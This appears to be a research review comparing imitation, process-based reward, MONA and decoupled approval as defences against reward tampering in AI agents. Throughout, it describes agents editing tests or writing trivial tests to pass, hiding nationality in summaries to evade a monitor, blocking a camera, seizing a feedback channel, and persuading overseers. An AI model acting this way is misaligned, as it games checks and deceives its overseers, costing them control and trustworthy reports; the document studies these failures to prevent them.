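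With imitation, the slow process has already produced the answer, and the model gets no reward for affecting what happens afterwards. If the slow process tampers with something once in a million runs, a perfect imitator will do so just as rarely.

But a perfect imitator also copies mistakes, so if the slow process is wrong 10% of the time, the imitator is too. Christiano thinks that imitation significantly impairs performance and creates "all kinds of artifacts". For example, a model trained on summaries written after reading 20 studies might plausibly learn to write as though it had read the studies, even when it hasn't.

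Training on the overseer's evaluation lets the model favour its best answers and drop the process's bad habits. Christiano considers this about as safe as imitation and more likely to be competitive. He suggests it might reduce the chance of being fatally uncompetitive by 30%, for example from 60% to 42%. He still thinks there is a good chance evaluation won't be enough, in which case developers would need new techniques or some careful use of outcomes.

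Distillation can also reintroduce outcome reward, even if no one calls it reinforcement learning. Suppose the bug-fixing model makes ten attempts, and the developer trains it to imitate the two that passed. If one of those passes was fake, the model learns to fake passes. When $R$ is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, and the baseline $b$ is zero, the policy-gradient update is the same as the update for imitating successful attempts. Christiano argues that banning reinforcement learning wouldn't prevent reward hacking, because developers could still use methods such as this one, known as *expert iteration*.

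Distilling a whole process into one call also hides the steps that people used to check. A developer can keep some of those steps visible by distilling each part separately. Ought describes a search engine in which one small network judges whether an author is an expert and others answer similar questions. Each network is opaque, but people can still read and check what passes between the networks. Distilling the parts separately saves less than distilling the whole process, so it would face the same competitive pressure as any other decomposition.

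### Cohen's alternative: larger imitators

Cohen would rather keep the imitation objective and make the imitators larger. He calls Christiano's position defensible if the overseer's reward is myopic, and he doesn't consider problems especially likely with either approach. But he thinks changing the objective is more likely to cause problems than making the model larger.

Christiano, by contrast, prefers smaller models trained on an overseer's evaluation. His main worry about large models is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training to protect its other goals. He links this risk to the complexity of whatever developers train end to end. He also thinks a limit on model size would be easier to enforce than a ban on reinforcement learning. He would change his mind if someone showed that training on an overseer's evaluation made deceptive alignment more likely at the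 same level of capability.

Cohen seems to have the better argument on the narrower question of interference with feedback. Training a model on evaluations gives it a score to influence, even over one step, while making an imitator larger does not. Christiano's argument for smaller models is mostly about a different danger, and a developer worried about both would have to decide which is greater. Nobody has compared a large imitator with a smaller model of equal ability trained on evaluations, so the choice is a matter of judgement.

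Cohen also thinks that Christiano overestimates the pressure to compete. He points out that few countries have nuclear weapons, although having them would seem to be an advantage. The United States, the European Union and China could strongly influence what other countries do. Large numbers of imitation learners could help governments enforce a ban on advanced reinforcement learning before anyone had built it. Christiano is also fairly optimistic about coordination but thinks it would have to work somewhat better than nuclear non-proliferation did.

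Another commenter argued that AI differs from most policies that countries forgo. Standard economic models suggest that advanced AI could make an economy ten to ten thousand times larger in a decade. A small country that ignored a ban could then overtake every other country, so a single defector might be enough to end the ban. That argument is strongest if the country could build such systems without computing hardware or expertise from countries that support the ban.

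### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

The case for decomposition also depended on what companies would build. Christiano saw AI systems learning to imitate human steps of reasoning and combining them, and he guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected it to make a big difference. He thought training agents end to end in complicated environments was the fastest way to make them capable and one of the least safe.

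Habryka also said he knew of almost no task where passing subproblems to separate model calls worked better than a good prompt. A commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, as a counterexample. Its developers had shown that its separate components improved its performance. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly with reinforcement learning.

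| Forecast from the 2023 thread | By October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Christiano: reasoning aloud and tools will increasingly outperform immediate answers | Broadly right |
| Christiano: end-to-end optimisation will add little | Looks wrong |
| Christiano: models trained end to end will still use recognisable steps and human tools | Mostly right so far |
| Christiano: 50% chance that hiding context between parts helps about as much as chain of thought | Unsettled |
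| Habryka: end-to-end optimisation will matter a lot | Looks right |
| Habryka: written reasoning will become less faithful as more of it moves inside the model | Some support, mainly from GPT-6 Astra |

Companies turned to outcome training on longer and longer tasks. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete has grown faster since 2024. Larger models, better tools and more computation probably contributed too, so the faster growth doesn't measure the effect of end-to-end training. But companies probably wouldn't have invested so heavily in end-to-end training if it added little.

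This also supports part of Christiano's argument, because companies evidently didn't think imitation and prompting alone would keep them competitive. But they chose to train on outcomes rather than on an overseer's evaluation, a choice Christiano hoped distillation would make unnecessary.

Christiano was right that training end to end wouldn't soon replace readable reasoning. Later replies in the same thread dispute how long this will last. One commenter cites research in which transformers, the usual design for language models, could not reliably combine even two facts without writing down the intermediate step. Another replies that models answer most questions correctly straight away and need visible reasoning only for the hardest ones. Both can be true, because as models improve, fewer questions are hard for them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a drop in monitorability for Astra, which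 shifts the evidence towards Habryka's view, though one model with an unusual architecture doesn't settle the dispute.

Christiano's post also suggested that language model agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking. That forecast has done badly for the agents companies built, since Baker and colleagues and METR found reward hacking in them. But Christiano was describing agents that imitate, at every step, what a person would approve of, while the companies trained theirs on outcomes. The hacking is therefore stronger evidence against his expectation of what the field would build than against the safety of the design he described.

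The agents in the Hugging Face incident also split up their work and wrote to each other in English, but no overseer had planned how to divide the work or checked each part before the next agent used it.

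## Rewarding each step by an overseer's judgement

An overseer who reads each proposed step before anyone acts on it can also set its reward, as in the process-based reward Christiano wants to use for distillation. But a step can still get credit for later rewards unless training stops passing them back to earlier steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined the two ideas in MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

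In MONA, myopic optimization trains each action only on its own reward, and non-myopic approval adds to that reward the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. In the introduction to an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Filan (2025) describes the target as a person's sense of whether an action is generally good.

### Two objectives side by side

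At step $t$, the two kinds of training favour the action that maximises:

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the reward that arrives with the action, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Both objectives take the future into account, but ordinary training uses what happened after the action, while MONA uses what the overseer expects to happen. *MONA* therefore rules out approval scores that a developer has derived from observed results.

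For a language model, this takes only a small change to the training code. In the bug-fixing example, the developer splits a 40-turn attempt into 40 one-turn attempts, adds the approval score to each turn's reward, and runs the usual policy-gradient update. Suppose the model edits a failing test at turn 12, and the tests pass at turn 40. Ordinary training reinforces the edit because the tests passed, whereas MONA reinforces it only if the overseer read the command and thought the edit was a good idea.

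The paper also proves that an ordinary agent choosing an action can have a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent can have one only over the action's immediate effect and the two rewards for that step, $r^I_t$ and $r^A_t$. The proof applies the path test to a diagram of each method. In ordinary training, a chain of arrows runs from the action through each later state to a reward that counts. In MONA, later rewards don't count towards the action's evaluation, so no such chain passes through the later states. The proof requires the approval score to be independent of those states, and it doesn't rule out the agent trying to influence the approval score itself.

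### A 20-step takeover and a one-step takeover

In the break-even example, an ordinary agent with 100 steps left does better by giving up 20 steps of honest work, at 0.6 each, to take over the feedback channel. A MONA agent compares only the rewards for the next step:

$$\text{honest work: } 0.6 + A_h \qquad\qquad \text{first step of preparation: } 0 + A_p$$

$A_h$ and $A_p$ are the overseer's approval scores for honest work and preparation. The agent gains from preparation only if the overseer rates it more than 0.6 higher than honest work. The length of the run doesn't appear in the comparison, so a longer run doesn't make the takeover more attractive. The overseer also doesn't need to recognise the preparation as an attack. If it looks like pointless copying of files, the overseer won't expect it to help with the task and will score honest work higher. The same reasoning applies to the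 19 steps that follow, because the captured channel gives reward only after the last of them.

Now suppose the agent can take over the channel in a single step, still with a 90% chance of success, and collect the higher reward immediately. Its expected reward is 0.9 plus the overseer's approval if it tampers, and 0.6 plus approval if it works honestly, so it does better by tampering unless the overseer rates tampering at least 0.3 lower than honest work. This time the overseer has to notice that something is wrong. If the approval score passes through the same channel, the agent may be able to raise that score as well.

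*MONA* argues that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. This seems right for a command that edits a test file, since the overseer can read the command, but it is less convincing for a misleading argument addressed to the overseer.

### Easy tests and hidden information

The DeepMind researchers tested the method on two language-model tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and two-step episodes. Ordinary agents and MONA agents received the same reward for each step. They differed only in whether the second step's reward was also credited to the first step during training.

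In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned reward for the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers trained each method with ten random seeds.

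Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every answer is the same, so simple code that didn't solve the problem could pass. Agents trained this way earned more reward in training than the MONA agents but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both kinds of agent tried easy tests during training, but MONA gave no incentive to keep writing them, because an easy test scores no better than a thorough one if both are correct.

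Some details of the set-up may have affected the size of the difference. The researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer, because Gemini already wrote such good code that training would otherwise have had little to improve. The length penalty probably also favoured easy tests, since they need less code, and every 100 characters of code reduced the reward as much as failing two of the ten tests. A MONA agent could still cheat within the second step by storing the expected answers in its code. The researchers saw this in some cases, but the length penalty made it a poor strategy.

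In the other task, the model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. A monitor lowered the reward for any summary that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

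Across five seeds, the ordinary agents scored higher than that and almost never set off the monitor. Their summaries carried information about nationality in a form the monitor didn't detect. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed at about 0.4.

So outcome training can teach a model to pass information to itself in ordinary-looking text, even if nobody suggests it. The loan task also shows why process-based reward isn't enough by itself. The ordinary agents also received a separate score for every summary, but training gave the summary credit for the decision that followed as well.

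### A longer horizon and a blocked camera

The third experiment comes closest to isolating the optimisation horizon. In a small grid world, the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each other step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can score with both boxes. This is the kind of tampering Cohen warned about with the timer, because the agent disables the device that ends the episode.

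The researchers used *value iteration*, which calculates the best action in each situation for a given horizon, and varied the horizon from one step to the full 50-step episode. The approval scores came from a policy that already did the task as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, tampering began at longer horizons when more boxes were needed, as the break-even calculation predicts.

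When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons still let it perform strongly without tampering. But in a real system, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes, and would have to use a low estimate.

Value iteration uses a complete model of the environment, so these results show which behaviour earns the most reward at each horizon, not what a network would learn by trial and error. The researchers also trained small neural networks with a policy-gradient method, but compared only a one-step horizon with the full one. In two of three ordinary runs, the agent learned to block the camera, while the agents trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned this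 in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task, so the method can work even after an agent has discovered how to tamper.

### When approval depends on what happens next

In a variant of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by a simulated outcome. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. Training was still myopic, but the summaries again contained hidden information about nationality.

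The agent no longer had a reason to help its own next step, but it could get more reward by influencing the frozen copy. The copy only had to react to how the agent had written the summary, and didn't need to know about any scheme. In the diagram, a path again ran from the summary through the decision to the reward.

*MONA* lists several ways to produce approval scores, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The main experiments used the second.

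| How the overseer scores an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | The overseer rejects plans that only the agent could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | The overseer misjudges the action |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders foresee that a hack will succeed and rate it highly |
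| Finishes the task personally, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent nudges the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the gridworld experiment and extends it to learned approval, treats the choice among these options as an open problem. MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval comes to depend more on outcomes, which could happen gradually when approval is learned. An approval model trained on people's forecasts keeps the agent's own results out of the score. But if the developer trains it on which past actions led to high rewards, and blocking the camera was one of them, the model will learn to approve of blocking the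 camera. The extension is a preprint without peer review, whereas *MONA* appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Judging an action that the agent didn't take

MONA leaves the agent with a reason to corrupt the score for the step it is taking. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove that reason too. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the overseer judges the other. Training updates only on the judged action.

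Suppose the overseer gives 1 to honest work and 0 to tampering, and the agent chooses tampering 10% of the time. When the agent carries out a tampering action, the feedback channel adds 10 to the score it reports. If the overseer judges the action the agent carries out, honest work gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so training reinforces tampering. With *decoupled approval*, the channel adds 10 in 10% of cases, whichever action the overseer is judging. Honest work then averages 2 and tampering averages 1, so training favors honest work.

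The general argument takes one line. Let $k$ be the judged action, $\delta(s,k)$ the overseer's real approval of it, and $c$ the amount that the other action adds to the score. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

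The final factor is always zero, because a policy can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely. That leaves the update the agent would have received from an untampered channel. The overseer doesn't need to know that tampering is possible.

This guarantee requires $c$ to be the same whichever action the overseer is judging, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. A rewritten grading script that always outputs 1 violates this assumption but does limited damage in the example above, because honest work still averages 1 and tampering averages only 0.1. A script that adds 10 only when the overseer is judging a tampering action is worse, because it raises the average for tampering to 1, the same as for honest work. Training then reinforces tampering if the agent tampers more than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect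 that the method can still work in such cases as long as the agent rarely tries to tamper.

The tests used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change that feedback by moving the blocks. Some agents used policy gradients, and others used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
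|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning over a long horizon | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a score it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, so the test could not have shown a better result than decoupled approval with policy gradients achieved. Most of the improvement came with the switch from long-horizon reward to myopic approval. The agents trained with myopic approval moved the blocks when they met them on the way to the apples but didn't go looking for them. A MONA agent should behave the same way in the break-even example, where it carries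 out the one-step takeover but doesn't prepare the 20-step one.

The experiment gave decoupled approval favourable conditions, because the approval scores came from a network that had learned the task with a secure reward. A human overseer might find it harder to judge an action that nobody carries out, since there is no result to look at. The method protects the score only from the action the agent carries out, so the overseer may still believe a persuasive but false explanation that comes with the judged action.

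### What counts as carrying out an action

Christiano thinks process-based reward is about as safe as imitation. He includes cases where an overseer decides the reward after reading a justification, listening to a debate about the action, or talking to AI assistants.

Cohen agrees in a sense but counts more things as executing an action. Suppose an agent proposes a plan to launch a product, and the overseer discusses it with a large group of people and AI assistants before deciding on the reward. In Cohen's view, the agent has already executed an action in that conversation, even if nobody launches the product.

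The control-incentive test supports Cohen on this point. Unlike imitation, this method creates a path from the proposal through the conversation to the reward, so the agent can have an incentive to control the conversation.

The difference matters more when the conversation is larger. *MONA* allows an overseer to commission a whole research project before scoring an action. If 200 people and AI assistants spend a month studying one proposal, training still counts that as a single step, but the proposal's text has a month to influence its readers. It might persuade an assistant to argue for the proposal or to change the file that holds the verdict. There are far fewer opportunities for such influence when one overseer reads a short proposal alone.

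Cohen thinks myopia within the conversation would be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, but doesn't know how much myopia that would take. Christiano's comparison with imitation is therefore most plausible when the evaluation is short and the people and systems involved can't affect anything else. A developer who makes the evaluation longer to get better forecasts also gives the agent more to influence.

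### Persuasion and the size of a step

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has examined a version of process-based reward that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained to him, in which people audit a random sample of the agent's proposals. Byrnes agrees that this avoids training an agent to seek power in the outside world, because the training signal never depends on how the agent's actions play out over time. But he expects the agent's explanations to grow more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check them. He still considers this much less bad than an agent that manipulates the auditors into helping it escape.

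A developer will probably have to accept some of this risk, since full human review would be very expensive. If the bug-fixing model makes 100,000 attempts of 40 turns each, an overseer has four million commands to judge. At one minute per command, that is about 33 years of full-time work. Auditing 1% of the commands would take about four months, but the updates would be based on far fewer judgements. If another model judges the commands instead, the agent can learn that model's weaknesses, as it can with any other grader.

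Even so, people can probably judge one command more reliably than the result of several weeks' work, so process-based reward can improve on outcome reward, even though it is still vulnerable to persuasion.

A "step" also has to be small enough to judge. The bug-fixing model might write a script that carries out all 20 preparation steps of a takeover and run it with one command. Training would treat this as a single action, and if the script also raised the reward for that turn, even a one-step horizon would reinforce it. *MONA* recommends keeping each step safely smaller than any in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. That limit shrinks as agents become more capable, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

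Steps can also be too small for an overseer to judge well. An overseer can't say much about a single mouse click, so one MONA researcher has suggested grouping perhaps 100 clicks into one step. The researcher would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action on a computer, which should prevent many silly mistakes. This relaxes the rule against using outcomes, and it is safer if the immediate result can't also influence the overseer.

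The effect of extending the horizon by a few steps isn't fully predictable either. If the first half of a long hack earns a high score by itself, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead can find it by chance and then complete the hack. *MONA* considers this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for long hacks, but this possibility means that no horizon provably rules out longer hacks.

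### Motives that approval doesn't create

An agent that had learned exactly what MONA rewards would write each email only to make it look like a good email to send, and wouldn't care whether anyone received it. This would be very odd, because even an employee who doesn't care about a project expects to see the boss next week, and so has some reason to care about the results.

Byrnes doubts that training would produce such an agent. To predict what the overseer will approve, the agent has to consider the consequences of its actions, because the overseer considers them too. Preferences about the future could therefore help the agent earn approval, so training would strengthen them. Training would not penalize these preferences as long as they led to the same actions as the wish for approval. The two might lead to different actions only when the agent gets a chance to do something drastic, and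 a penalty would then come too late.

The length of a step matters as well. In Karnofsky's version, an agent can think privately for five hours and then propose one email, and this counts as one step as long as the agent has no contact with the outside world during that time. Byrnes argues that training an agent to think well for five hours teaches it to plan, to pursue its own goals and to look for unusual solutions. It could use the same skills to plan beyond the next approval score. Karnofsky is more hopeful that process-based reward would make substantial progress on the overall problem.

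*MONA* doesn't claim to prevent this. Training under MONA gives an agent no reason to set up later hacks, but the agent may have motives from elsewhere, such as a character its developers tried to give it. The objection is sound, but it applies at least as much to outcome training, which can strengthen the same preferences and also rewards the agent directly for acting on them.

### Useful steps that no overseer would approve

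In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took one of its moves, now known as Move 37, for a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* concedes that its method would probably never have learned that move, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. The method can't distinguish a strange action that works brilliantly from one that only appears to work, so training with it discourages both.

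Byrnes expects agents trained this way to perform much worse on less exotic work too. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask what temperature its factory tempers steel at. The overseer can't tell whether this is useful without knowing most of what the agent has learned about the project. The overseer has to rate the email above many similar ones that would achieve nothing, because the agent has no other reason to prefer it. If one email in 1,000 is useful and the overseer also gives top marks to 1% of the others, an agent that picks at random from the top-rated emails will choose the useful one only about one time in 11.

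The theoretical results in *MONA* are more encouraging. If the approval score equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. For example, an expert who picks the second-best option one time in five, but always ranks the options correctly when asked, would train an agent that always picks the best one, whereas an agent trained to imitate the expert would copy the mistakes. This supports Christiano's view that evaluation can beat imitation. However, it assumes that the overseer knows the value of each action, which the overseer in Byrnes's example doesn't.

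Some mistakes by the overseer would also do little harm. One of MONA's researchers gives the example of an agent that is booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves of a click on the menu, the agent can go back at the next step and click on the booking page, so the mistake only slows it slightly. That is a fair reply for tasks where the agent can undo its steps and the overseer can see what the goal requires, but designing an aeroplane may not be such a task.

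*MONA* recommended in 2025 that developers improve their monitoring before resorting to the method, because they could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident, in which nobody acted on the agents' written plans for days, is a reason to reconsider how far developers can rely on monitoring.

A developer who wanted to switch to MONA would need to know how much performance would be lost on long tasks, which the two-step experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash don't measure. The DeepMind team tried more realistic settings but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at the time, and its core members have since moved on to other projects. Companies now run that kind of training routinely, so they could compare the two methods on the same 40-turn coding tasks and use held-out tests to measure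 how much of any reward lost under MONA had come from real work.
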